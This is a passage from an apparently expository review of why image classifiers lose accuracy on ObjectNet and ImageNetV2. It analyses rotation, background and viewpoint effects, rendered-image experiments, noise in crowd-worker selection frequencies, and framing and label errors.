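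These figures make the background gap weak evidence that rooms affect accuracy, though they don't prove that rooms have no effect. The viewpoint gap is hard to attribute to chance alone. A rough correction treats real differences within a class as a source of scatter independent of chance, so the square of the observed gap equals the square of the gap expected from chance plus the square of the real gap. This puts the real gap at 0 to 7 points for background and 11 or 12 for viewpoint. With those values and the full 20 points for rotation, moving from average to best conditions would gain at most about 20 points instead of 25, leaving a loss of 20 to 25 points.

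The same correction is impossible for rotation because Barbu and colleagues did not state how they grouped the rotations, and the size of the groups determines how much of the gap is luck. They must have grouped them, because ObjectNet has only about three photographs per class at each of the fifty rotations. If they had ranked all fifty separately, the best rotation in a typical class would have scored at least 67% and the worst 0%, a much larger gap than their 20 points. They also warned that some classes lack certain rotations, which leaves few images per class in the later bins of their graph. The worst-ranked bins may therefore average over a different set of classes from the best-ranked ones.

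Two checks would separate luck from real effects. An analyst could use half of the photographs to choose each class's best room, then measure accuracy in that room on the other half, where the luck does not carry over. Or she could shuffle the room labels within each class many times, repeating the ranking each time, to see how large a gap arises by chance.

The workers posed the objects inexactly, which makes the rotation labels less accurate and could make the measured gap of 20 points too low. The gap could also be too high by chance.

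### The retraining test

Barbu and colleagues also argued from fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a network on a small number of new images. ObjectNet's licence forbids this, but they made one exception for themselves. They kept ResNet-152's internal features as they were and retrained only its last layer, which turns the features into a class. With the overlap classes, the results were:

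| ObjectNet photographs per class used for retraining | Top-1 accuracy on ObjectNet |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 8 | 39% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 64 | 50% |

Training on eight images per class raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 10 points, compared with about 37 points in a survey of eleven other image collections cited by the ObjectNet paper. With all 313 classes, accuracy reached only 23%, 28% and 31% after retraining on 8, 16 and 64 images per class. The paper concluded that ObjectNet is difficult because of its controls for rotation, viewpoint and background, not because of the particulars of its data.

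The test rules out some trivial explanations. If ObjectNet's photographs had differed from ImageNet's only by a simple quirk, such as a colour cast from phone cameras that shifted all the features in the same way, a new last layer trained on a few examples could probably have compensated for it. Accuracy would then have come close to ImageNet's level, but it stopped about 20 points short.

But the test cannot show that the difficulty comes from rotation, viewpoint and background. Dim light, blur, clutter and unusual teapots could also cause errors that persist after retraining, for the same reason that odd rotations do. If the network's features don't capture what identifies a blurry teapot, a new last layer can't recognize it. Eight or even 64 photographs per class are also too few to cover the variety of homes and objects.

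The comparison with the eleven collections is also uneven. Judging by Barbu and colleagues' explanation of the smallest gains, the baseline for those collections was a classifier trained on one image per class, which has a lot to gain from seven more. ResNet-152 had already been trained on ImageNet's photographs of the overlap classes, typically more than a thousand for each, so eight more should improve its accuracy less, regardless of what makes ObjectNet hard.

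The gain from 64 images is 21 points, about half of the original drop. Part of it may come from having fewer possible answers, since a last layer retrained on the overlap classes would presumably choose among 113 instead of ImageNet's 1,000. Part may come from learning what these objects look like in ordinary homes. A more informative test would retrain the last layer only on kitchen photos, then compare its accuracy in kitchens and washrooms on photos by workers whose images were not used in the retraining. If background were the obstacle, the gain should be larger in kitchens.

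### Rotating an object and changing nothing else

Rendered images avoid most of these problems. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) used them to test rotation. Its image set, ObjectPose, has 27,540 images of 17 objects, including a forklift, a cannon and a rocking chair. Abbas and Deny turned each object around one axis at a time in steps of two degrees, in front of three backgrounds, and counted anything more than 10 degrees from upright as an unusual pose.

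All 38 networks tested were less accurate on the unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 points, with an average loss of 29.5. The network with the smallest loss was trained on 300 million images. Accuracy was lowest when the object was turned by 90 degrees, and it fell somewhat more when the turn brought new sides of the object into view than when the object only rotated within the plane of the picture.

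The largest of these losses is as big as the whole ObjectNet drop, but that doesn't show that rotation alone could explain the drop. Abbas and Deny chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, which left room for a large loss. They also chose axes that produced strange views. For example, they did not spin a truck around its vertical axis, because a truck looks normal from the side or the back. ObjectNet includes plates, bottles and other highly symmetrical objects, which look much the same after many rotations.

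Abbas and Deny found a much smaller loss with real photographs. They compared frames from CO3D, a collection of videos that people made by walking around everyday objects, with ImageNetV2 photographs of the same ten categories. The average difference in accuracy was 5.2 points, and four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. Abbas and Deny suggest that people who walk around an object don't necessarily film it from all the unusual angles that a renderer can produce. The measured effect of pose therefore ranges from 5 points to 45, depending on the poses, the objects and the network. ObjectNet's rotations were spread over a whole sphere, so they resemble the rendered poses more than the filmed ones, but the ObjectPose figures still can't be applied to ObjectNet.

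They also combined rotation with size. Turning objects around all three axes and shrinking them lowered accuracy by 24.5 to 78.2 points compared with the usual poses. For most networks, the chance of recognising a small, rotated object closely matched the chance of recognising a small one multiplied by the chance of recognising a rotated one. If a network recognises 70% of rotated objects and 60% of small ones, multiplying predicts 42% for objects that are both, while subtracting both losses from 100% predicts 30%. So the two factors interact if we measure effects in percentage points, but not if we measure them as ratios. This is a reason to take the multiplying row of the earlier table seriously, although ObjectNet's factors may not combine as rotation and size do.

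The effect of rotation also depended on the background, in ways that varied between networks. The weaker networks did better when only the object was rotated, while the best did better when the whole picture was, apparently because the mismatch between a tilted object and an upright scene lowered their accuracy. A breakdown for ResNet-152 alone might therefore misrepresent the other five networks that Barbu and colleagues tested.

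*Objaverse* (2022), which presents a large library of 3D objects, includes a test that resembles the ObjectNet ranking. It compares a classifier's accuracy on a randomly oriented object with the share of objects it recognises in at least one of 12 random orientations. The paper attributes the large gap between the two to unusual orientations, but picking the best of 12 attempts would produce a gap in any case. A classifier with a 30% chance of success at every orientation would recognise almost 99% of objects at least once. The object and the plain background stay the same, so the orientation must be changing the classifier's answer, but the gap doesn't show that the classifier fails on the unusual orientations in particular.

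### Backgrounds, clutter and the coffee in a mug

*3DB* is a software tool that renders an object under chosen conditions and records how a classifier labels it. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) used it to test a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with one 3D model for each of 16 classes. When they placed the objects in 20 environments at random positions, orientations and sizes, average accuracy was five times higher in a factory yard than on a gray pier. Background mattered much more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball, and orientation mattered more for the drill than for the baseball.

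Leclerc and colleagues then placed a coffee mug in 408 environments. The network was most accurate with skies, fields and mountains, and least accurate with indoor scenes, cities and buildings, even though people keep mugs indoors. Accuracy tended to be higher on clean backgrounds than on complicated ones. Using the number of edges in the background as a measure of complexity, they found that the network made more mistakes when there were more edges.

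This result weakens the ceiling calculated from ObjectNet's rooms. The ceiling assumes that every condition in ImageNet also occurs in ObjectNet, which is doubtful for background because all four rooms are indoors. If ImageNet has many objects against lawns, skies or plain studio walls, even ObjectNet's easiest room may be harder than a typical ImageNet background, and comparing rooms would miss most of the effect. Background in the wide sense could therefore explain more of the drop than the 15-point gap suggests, even if nearly all of that gap is luck. Ali Borji's *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) is consistent with this, reporting gains of 20 to 30 points when networks were given only the object's part of each photograph. The room label would not capture this effect, because it is "kitchen" for both a bare counter and a pile of dishes.

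Leclerc and colleagues also found an interaction between object size and background. The network was generally very accurate on an orange at twice the normal size, but it failed on the same enlarged orange in one mountain scene in the late afternoon. Varying size and background one at a time would not have revealed this failure.

Another of their experiments varied the contents of the mug, which hardly anyone would list as a factor. They had noticed that accuracy fell when the inside of the mug was visible, and suspected that the network relied on seeing coffee. So they filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same answer for every mixture in only 20.7% of the views. With more water it tended to answer "bucket", and with more milk "cup" or "pill bottle". Two photographs in the same ObjectNet cell could easily differ in this way, with one mug full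 and the other empty.

Leclerc and colleagues tested whether failures in rendered scenes also occur in real ones by rebuilding some of the scenes in a studio. For each object, they chose five scenes that the network had got right and five that it had got wrong. The network's success or failure on the photograph matched its result on the rendering in 85% of cases. Unrelated results would have matched only half the time, because half of the chosen scenes were failures. The agreement is good evidence that the rendered failures are real, although the test covered few objects and agreement was lower for metallic ones such as the hammer.

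The experiment's main weakness is that it used a single 3D model for each class, so the effects of background and orientation it found for "mug" are effects for that particular mug. On a plain white background, the network recognised the mug 13.4% of the time and the baseball every time, whereas on ImageNet photographs it was right on 42% of mugs and 66% of baseballs.

### Main effects that come from a few combinations

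*The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) compares several factors by changing them one at a time. Changing the pose, background or size reduced accuracy considerably, while changing an object's position or the colour of the light made little difference. The suggested reason is that developers routinely shift and recolour training images, which imitates changes in position and light, but no simple edit of a flat picture can show an object's other side. These results support Barbu and colleagues' choice to test rotation and background. They also give a reason to worry about size, which ObjectNet's workers controlled only through an outline on a screen.

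Measuring how factors interact requires varying them in combination, not just one at a time. *PUG* (2023) is a family of image sets made with the software behind many video games. Its ImageNet test set varies one factor at a time, while its animal set has all 215,040 combinations of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations, with one image for each.

In one *PUG* experiment, a network trained on images with 50 of the backgrounds was over 99% accurate on those images and 80% accurate on images with the other 14 backgrounds. With only 30 training backgrounds, accuracy on the rest fell significantly. Including some animals against every background in the training set made the results worse, while including some animals with every texture improved them once there were at least ten such animals. Results for one factor are therefore a poor guide to results for another,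 and the size of a background effect depends on how many backgrounds are in the training set. For ImageNet, that number is large but has not been counted.

The average effect of background may also come from very few pairings. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) tested 20 classifiers on composites that paired object labels with background labels in 64 combinations. Four labels accounted for most of the drop. The two hardest combinations, an airplane on a building and a truck on the sea, were the same on two separate sets of images. Accuracy for a car on clouds, which seems no less odd, was slightly above average on both sets, so how odd a pairing looks to people does not predict whether it is hard.

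That study also looks for the hard pairings again on new images, to guard against the problem with ObjectNet's rankings. On a third image set, the hardest pairing kept its drop, but the drop was no longer clearly larger than that of the hardest random pairing. The hardest of many random choices is a strict but appropriate comparison for a "worst condition".

### The unused factor labels

Barbu and colleagues recorded the room, rotation and viewpoint requested for every ObjectNet photograph, and they write that the collection comes with additional per-image annotations. Widely available copies seem to lack them. The description of a Hugging Face copy mentions only class labels, and the mapping files in the GitHub repository for Borji's study, *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (2020), translate between class names. No published study appears to have fitted a statistical model to the factor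 labels, although the 2019 breakdown leaves obvious work to do.

Such a model would use a photograph's class, room, rotation and viewpoint to estimate the chance that a network recognises it. It could let the effect of a room differ between groups of classes. It could also pull estimates based on few photographs towards the overall average, so that rooms that scored well by chance would no longer inflate the gaps. It would also show how much of the variation in the network's success the factors fail to predict. The licence forbids tuning any model on ObjectNet, but that condition seems meant for image classifiers, and analysing a classifier's answers doesn't change the classifier.

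Even a perfect model of ObjectNet would supply only half of what the formula needs. Someone would also have to label ImageNet's photographs of the overlap classes for background, rotation and viewpoint. The validation set has fifty photographs per class, so there would be roughly 6,000 to label, a small job compared with building either dataset. The background labels would need categories for gardens, streets and studio walls, but ObjectNet has no photographs with those backgrounds to compare.

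## The reproduced test set, where the drop appeared with no factor named

ObjectNet deliberately varied rotation, viewpoint and room, but its photographers, cameras and screening rules also differed from ImageNet's. Some of the accuracy drop might therefore have appeared with any new test set. Recht and colleagues tried to keep everything the same as in ImageNet when they built ImageNetV2, but classifiers still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. A 2020 reanalysis traced about 70% of the average loss to an error in how Recht's team matched the new images to the old ones.

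### Repeating every step

Recht and colleagues reproduced the validation set because nearly all its photographs came from one site, Flickr, and because most published accuracies are measured on it. They searched Flickr for each class name and its synonyms, using photographs from the year after ImageNet's collection ended in July 2012 and adding a second year for classes with too few good pictures. They didn't use the original dates, which would have avoided any change over time, because ImageNet's collectors might already have taken the best photographs from those years. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might rely on a model trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that classifiers recognise. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

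Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 images with a class name, a definition and a Wikipedia link. They ticked every image that contained the object, whatever else was in it. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. ImageNet's organisers had used a similar vote, but they never published the number of votes each class required, and the workers from 2010 to 2012 could not be rehired. So Recht and colleagues hid original validation images in every grid, at least three of them from the class in question, and used the workers' votes on those images as the standard for the new ones to match.

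Recht and colleagues matched the images class by class, because selection frequencies varied widely between classes. Original photographs of African elephants had selection frequencies of 0.8 to 1.0. Pictures of nails scored much lower, because many workers thought the class meant fingernails. For each class, they sorted the original images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. The finished set has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the originals, so by this measure the new set should have been very slightly easier.

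Finally, the team inspected every new picture next to a sample of originals. They removed mislabeled pictures, near-duplicates, blurry pictures and pictures of very small objects, and corrected any visible differences between the two sets. For example, about half of the new great white shark pictures showed museum models or statues, so the team replaced some of them with pictures of live sharks. The review took 33 rounds, and the team ran no classifier on the pictures until it was finished. It raised a ResNet's accuracy by about 4 points.

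The review is one reason why the drop had no identified factor. Recht and colleagues thought that a loss with an obvious cause, such as a larger share of black-and-white photographs, would not have been very interesting, so they corrected such differences when they noticed them. Any differences that remained were ones that careful people had missed in a side-by-side comparison.

### The size of the drop

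The 64 neural networks tested lost between 10.3 and 13.6 points of top-1 accuracy on the reproduced test set. The best network's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96.2% to 90.1%. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had a top-5 accuracy of 89%, so the drop equals about five years of progress. Chance in the choice of 10,000 images cannot explain the drop, because even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most about two points either way.

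The networks' ranking hardly changed. Their new accuracies lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A network that scores 60% on the original set would score about 46% on the new one, and a network that scores 80% would score about 69%. A gain of 20 points on the original set corresponds to a gain of about 22 on the new one. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of image difficulty that would produce such a line, though they do not claim it is the true explanation.

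### The same result on CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues also reproduced the test set of CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". Its pictures are 32 pixels wide and come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords. The team found the keyword behind every CIFAR-10 image and chose about 2,000 new pictures with nearly the same keyword proportions, including the share of stealth bombers among the airplanes. One team member selected the pictures, as students had for the original dataset, and another checked them, as the original researchers had. The 34 classifiers lost between 3 and 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new pictures. The best fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and ordinary networks lost about 8 points.

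Networks for CIFAR-10 are cheap to train, which allowed several checks:

- About 8% of the original test images are near-duplicates of training images, and classifiers get almost all of these right. Leaving them out would lower a typical network's original accuracy by only 0.6 points.
- Re-tuning one network's training settings raised its accuracy on the new pictures from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- Adding about 1,000 of the new pictures to the training set raised accuracy on the rest from 84.9% to 85.4% at best.
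- Nine graduate students labelled the pictures that the fewest networks got right, about 5% of each set. On average they did 0.8 points better on the new pictures.

In another check, the researchers trained networks to tell the new pictures from the old. The best was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence that the two sets are alike, because a difference large enough to lower accuracy by 8 points can leave them almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose that 8% of the new pictures are of a hard kind that the old set lacks, and the rest are the same in both. A network that labelled only the hard pictures as new would be right about every old picture and 8% of the new ones, which is 54% overall. The 95% interval around the 53.1% includes 54%.

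### Tuning, a changed source, or luck

Recht and colleagues write the drop as a sum of three gaps. Let S be the original test images and D the imaginary endless supply from which they came, and let S′ and D′ be the same for the new set. With A for accuracy,

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. Developers have spent years testing designs on the same validation images and keeping whichever scored best, so some of the winning scores may reflect luck on those particular images. The second is the distribution gap, a systematic difference between the distributions from which the old and new images were drawn. The third is the sampling gap, which is at most one or two percentage points. Nobody can measure A(D) or A(D′), so any evidence for attributing the drop to one bracket over another has to be indirect.

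Their main argument against tuning as the cause is that newer networks lose the least accuracy on fresh images, since the line plotting new accuracy against original accuracy has a slope above 1. Newer networks came after more trials on the original images, so they should have lost the most if tuning had inflated the scores.

In a second check, Recht and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 five times, each time moving the validation images into the training set and testing the network on 50,000 former training images instead. If the network's design suited only the validation images, accuracy should have fallen. Top-5 accuracy was about 92.6% on each of the five substitute test sets, compared with 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2.

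Neither argument is conclusive. Tuning might have raised every network's score by the same amount, which would not affect the slope, and developers also choose settings that work well on the training images. Still, given the retraining result, tuning to the validation images is unlikely to explain much of the 8-point loss. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the most likely cause, and that the gap most likely came from the workers' subjective votes.

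### Three test sets from one pool

They had direct evidence that the vote matters. They built two more test sets of 10,000 images each from the same pool of candidates. One contained images drawn at random from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other contained the ten most often selected images in each class. They reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
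|---|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The changes are averages over the networks, compared with the original validation set. Average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and last sets, roughly the gap between the best and worst networks after AlexNet. All three sets come from the same website and years, and a clear majority of workers accepted the average picture in each. Many dataset papers would describe the rule for counting votes in a sentence, but changing it here turned a large loss into a small gain.

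A straight line between the table's last two rows gives zero change in accuracy at a selection frequency of about 0.90. The original images averaged only 0.71, yet the networks classified them as accurately as they would new images averaging about 0.90. Either the new images were much harder than original images with the same selection frequency, or selection frequency did not measure the same thing in the two sets.

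### Why a matched image is harder than its votes suggest

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason for the second possibility. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would tick it. The errors favour neither set until somebody uses the votes to choose images.

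They explain this with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins whose record matches the first pile. About one fair coin in a thousand will show ten heads. The chosen coins now have the same record as the trick ones, but they will average five heads in the next ten flips. Looking at the first ten flips again will never reveal the mistake. Calling a room the "best" for teapots because a classifier happened to score well there is the same kind of error.

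The candidate images correspond to the fair coins, because most pictures from a Flickr search are poor examples of the class. Recht and colleagues expected only about a tenth to be good enough. Among images with the same high vote, a candidate is therefore more likely than an original to be a mediocre picture that scored well by chance, because the originals had already passed an earlier round of voting.

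Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which the candidate images' true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution, whose shape between 0 and 1 depends on two numbers, α and β. For the original images, the numbers are α + 1 and β, which shifts the distribution towards higher frequencies. With α = β = 2, the average frequency is 0.5 for candidates and 0.6 for originals. If seven out of ten workers select an image, the best estimate of its true frequency is then 0.64 for a candidate and 0.67 for an original.

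Now match the sets. Each candidate gets n votes, of which k are ticks, and the collector accepts it with a probability that depends on how much more common that count is among the originals than among the candidates. In this case the probability is proportional to (k + α)/(n + α + β). An image with true frequency s gets ns ticks on average, so its average weight in the new set is

(ns + α)/(n + α + β)

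A collector who knew s, the share of people who would tick a picture, would use s as its weight. With ten workers and α = β = 2, a doubtful picture that 20% of people would tick gets a weight of 0.29 instead of 0.20, and a clear one that 90% would tick gets 0.79 instead of 0.90. The new set therefore has too many doubtful pictures and too few clear ones.

Algebra shows that the new set is a mixture of two distributions. The intended one, that of the original images, has weight n/(n + α + β), and that of the unfiltered candidates has the remaining weight. With ten workers, the intended distribution has a weight of 10/14, or 71%. It would have 56% with five workers and 91% with forty, but no finite number gives 100%. With ten workers, the average true frequency is 0.57 when it should be 0.60. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since the real pool had a different shape.

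### Counting again with forty workers

To expose the error, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes, with 40 workers judging each ImageNetV2 image and each image in a sample from the original set. Each grid mixed ten images from each set with other Flickr pictures and a few controls. On average, workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set, previously about 2 points ahead, was now 4.5 points behind.

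Both averages are well above those of 2019. Engstrom and colleagues paid workers more, admitted only those with a record of accepted work, and showed them grids with more genuine examples of the class. Any of these changes could have raised the averages. The workers could not tell which set an image came from, so better workers should have affected both sets in much the same way. The new workers could still have had different standards that happened to favour the old images.

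Engstrom and colleagues used the 2019 votes to repeat the image selection without the manual review. When they used five votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from about 12 points to 14, as expected if noisy votes caused the drop. They also selected images using five votes per image and checked the selection against the votes they had set aside. The selected images averaged 0.71 on the votes used to pick them but 0.69 on the others.

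A third test seems the most convincing because it measures accuracy directly. They first removed every candidate that fewer than two of four spare workers had selected, then matched the remaining pool to the original images using five other votes. The resulting test set had almost the same average selection frequency as one drawn from the full pool, but classifiers scored about 3 points higher on it. If matching had worked as intended, the quality of the starting pool would not have affected accuracy.

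### From 11.7 points to 3.6

To estimate how much the error had lowered accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues split the drop as in the background example, with true selection frequency as the condition z. They estimated a classifier's accuracy on ImageNetV2 reweighted to match the original images' mix of selection frequencies. The residual drop is the gap between this estimate and the classifier's accuracy on the original images. Reweighting the original images to match ImageNetV2's mix instead could give a somewhat different split.

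The true frequencies can't be observed, so they made three estimates, each averaged over more than a hundred networks. The simplest treats the 40 votes as exact. It groups the new images by their number of ticks, takes a classifier's accuracy in each group, and averages these accuracies, weighted by how common each number of ticks is among the original images. This lowers the gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, so the estimate contains a smaller amount of the error it is meant to correct.

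The second estimate uses the jackknife, a standard method for removing such errors. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of workers n grows, its size can be calculated from how much the estimate changes when one worker's votes are left out. The calculation leaves out each of the 40 workers in turn, averages the 40 results, and multiplies the difference between that average and the full estimate by 39. The correction is about 1.1 points, so leaving out one worker changed the estimate by only about 0.03 points on average. The remaining gap is 4.6 points. Engstrom and colleagues think this is still too high, because the error shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/n.

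For the third, they fitted a model of the true frequencies. The model treats each set's frequencies as a mixture of three beta distributions and each vote as a biased coin flip. A smooth curve then relates a classifier's accuracy to the true frequency. Combining that curve with the original set's distribution gives a gap of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

| Estimate | Explained by selection frequency (points) | Residual drop (points) |
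|---|---|---|
| Matching with the 2019 votes | 0 | 11.7 |
| Reweighting with 40 votes | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Jackknife | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Fitted model | 8.1 | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The figures fall steadily as the methods remove more of the noise, as they should if the argument is right. The last figure depends most on assumptions. Its margin of error comes from resampling the images, so it doesn't account for the possibility that beta distributions are the wrong shape, although using more of them, or fewer than half the workers, changed the result little. A residual of 3 to 5 points seems reasonable. That is about the size of the manual review's 4-point effect, so a somewhat stricter or more lenient reviewer could have produced a difference just as large.

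The correction also weakens the main argument against tuning. In the fitted model, it lowers the slope of the line between old and new accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so newer networks gain about as much on the new images as on the old ones, rather than more. Heavy tuning would still produce a different pattern, and the retraining check with ResNet-50 does not depend on the slope.

Engstrom and colleagues name two further biases that they did not correct. First, some workers select far more pictures than others whatever the class, but the model treats all workers alike. The team expects that allowing for this would explain more of the gap. Second, workers' standards may have shifted between the two projects. Both the workers of 2010 to 2012 and the later workers approved the original images, while only the later workers approved the new ones. This would make the original images easier,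 but measuring the effect would require knowing more about the first vote. The rest of the gap could come from a real change in the photographs or from tuning.

Recht and colleagues did not match votes for CIFAR-10, so noise in the votes can't have caused ordinary networks to lose about 8 points there. One team member picked the images and another checked them, and either might have been slightly more tolerant of odd images than the students who labeled the original 2009 dataset.

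### A human judgement as the explanation

Unlike background or viewpoint, selection frequency can't be read off a photograph and has to be measured by having a group of people vote. An image may get fewer votes because the object is small, dark, half hidden or unusual, or because the class name is unclear. Any of these could also mislead a classifier. Adjusting for selection frequency adjusts for all of them at once, to the extent that they affect the vote.

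The 8.1 points are evidence that people also find the new images harder to confirm, and that this is associated with most of the classifiers' loss, but they don't identify what changed in the pictures. In the same way, adjusting for doctors' estimates of how ill each patient was would probably account for most of the difference in death rates between two hospitals, since doctors consider nearly everything relevant, but it wouldn't show whether one hospital had older patients or more cancer. Recht and colleagues suggested that the images might differ in object size, photo filters and unusual poses, but they did not test any of these.

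Selection frequency is also an imperfect measure of how hard an image is for a classifier. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) compares it with a ResNet-50's accuracy, class by class. Classes with higher selection frequencies generally had higher accuracy, with some exceptions, and the paper warns against relying on selection frequency where classes are very similar or images show several objects. Workers answer a yes-or-no question about one class name, while a classifier has to choose among 1,000. Nearly everyone might accept an image as an English foxhound, but a classifier could still confuse it with another of the 120 dog breeds, and that difficulty would stay in the residual.

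### Several objects and wrong labels

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that more of the images in ImageNetV2 than in the original test set contain objects from several classes, and attributes a substantial part of the drop to this. As with the apple beside the strawberry, a classifier can be marked wrong for correctly naming an object in the image. On this account, much of the drop comes from the scoring, not from failures of recognition.

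Most mistakes of this kind don't count as errors under top-5 scoring, so a loss caused only by second objects should mostly disappear. The average top-5 drop was still 8.2 points, and the best network's top-5 error rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. Unless many of the pictures are very crowded, something else must also be making them harder.

It is also unclear how much this explanation overlaps with the 8.1 points explained by selection frequency. Workers were told to ignore other objects, so the effect of a second object would be in the residual. But some workers may have passed over crowded pictures anyway, in which case the two explanations partly cover the same loss, and adding them would count that part twice. Sorting the images by both selection frequency and number of objects would settle this.

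Wrong labels are another possible cause. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) selected the ImageNetV2 images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong, then tested 36 other classifiers. Their accuracy was 72% on the whole test set, 23% on the selected images, and 45% on the selected images whose labels the study could verify. Some of the hardest images therefore seem to have wrong labels, despite the 33 rounds of review. But clearer pictures are easier to verify, so part of the rise from 23% to 45% may come from leaving out obscure ones. The original validation set has wrong labels too, so wrong labels can explain the accuracy drop only if they are more common in the new set. The classifiers were still 27 points less accurate on the verified images than on the whole set, so many of these images must be hard for some other reason.

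## What has been found in the unexplained part

Rotation, viewpoint and room probably leave more than a third of the accuracy drop on ObjectNet unexplained. On ImageNetV2, 3 to 5 points of the drop remain after correcting for noisy votes. Researchers have looked for other causes in the pictures' framing, their labels, unrecorded conditions, and how hard the pictures are for people. Clutter and framing seem to matter most on ObjectNet, and extra valid answers account for a few points on ImageNetV2. Researchers had listed some of these causes before running the tests and found others only afterwards.

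### Boxes around the objects

Many ObjectNet photographs show several objects in a home, but the classifier is scored on only its top guess, or top five, for the whole picture. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the overlap classes and gave six networks only the part inside the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the scores Barbu and colleagues published. In one of the largest changes, accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% on whole photographs to 70.3% on boxes.

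When Borji ran the whole photographs through his own software, the gain from the boxes was 20 to 30 points. The boxed scores are the same in both comparisons, but his scores on whole photographs were lower than the published ones. He suggests this is because he didn't use test-time augmentation, which combines a network's answers over several altered copies of each picture, but he couldn't check because the original code wasn't available. *ObjectNet Dataset* estimates that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if boxes added 30 points to the published scores.

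Cropping a picture to a box around an object removes the neighbouring objects, but it also centres and enlarges the object. If a mug takes up a quarter of the picture's width, it is about 56 pixels wide in a network input 224 pixels wide. After cropping, it fills the input. The gain therefore reflects changes in clutter, position and size together. In other experiments, Borji found that cutting objects out along their outlines helped more than cropping to a box, so the surroundings probably affect accuracy apart from size.

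A more serious problem is that he compared boxed ObjectNet photographs with whole ImageNet ones. ImageNet photographs have less clutter, but boxing would make some of them easier too. The part of the drop that framing explains is the accuracy gain from boxing on ObjectNet minus the gain on ImageNet, which is smaller than the ObjectNet gain alone unless boxing doesn't help on ImageNet at all.

Object detectors provide another check because they draw their own boxes and are trained on crowded scenes. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* tested two detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 classes. Average precision fell from 51.2% on COCO to 23.9% on ObjectNet for one detector, and from 49.1% to 20.3% for the other. For large objects alone, the first detector's score fell from 64.8% to 24.7%. Neither small objects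 nor a lack of training on cluttered scenes can account for a loss that large. Some of it may come from the scoring, because the ObjectNet photographs have only one boxed object each, and a detector can be penalized for correctly finding a second chair.

Test designers could have included clutter and framing as named factors from the start. Torralba and Efros suspected in 2011 that photographers' framing habits biased image datasets, and a NeurIPS reviewer complained in 2019 that ObjectNet didn't control clutter. A designer could easily have told workers to clear the table before taking a photo. It would have been much harder to predict that clutter and framing might have as large an effect as rotation.

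### Zooming, and the shape of a phone picture

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, changed the framing on both test sets. They resized each picture to 36 different scales and cut out nine regions at each, which gave 324 versions. They then counted a picture as recognised if a network got at least one version right. For a ResNet-50, the results were:

| Versions tried per picture | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
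|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard crop) | 75.8% | 36.2% |
| 36 most useful | 94.5% | 69.6% |
| All 324 | 96.8% | 76.8% |

With 36 versions, accuracy rose 33 points on ObjectNet and 19 on ImageNet. The difference suggests that better framing might close about 15 points of the gap, similar to what Borji found with boxes.

But repeated guessing raises these scores. Picking at random among 113 classes would give at least one right answer in 36 tries for 27% of the pictures, and in 324 tries for 94%. With all 324 versions, the ResNet-50 does worse than random guessing because its guesses on similar crops tend to repeat, so the last row is weak evidence about ObjectNet. The 36-version row is more informative, but Taesiri and colleagues picked those versions partly by how many pictures they helped the networks get right. That selection makes the versions look better than they are, as it does for the "best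 room" in the factor breakdown.

Accuracy improves much less when the method doesn't use the correct labels. In another experiment, Taesiri and colleagues adjusted a ResNet-50 to each test picture to make its answers more confident and consistent across 16 random zooms. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on ObjectNet and 1.4 on ImageNet, which narrowed the gap between them by about 1.5 points. So although most ObjectNet pictures contain a crop that the network can recognise, that crop is hard to find without the correct label.

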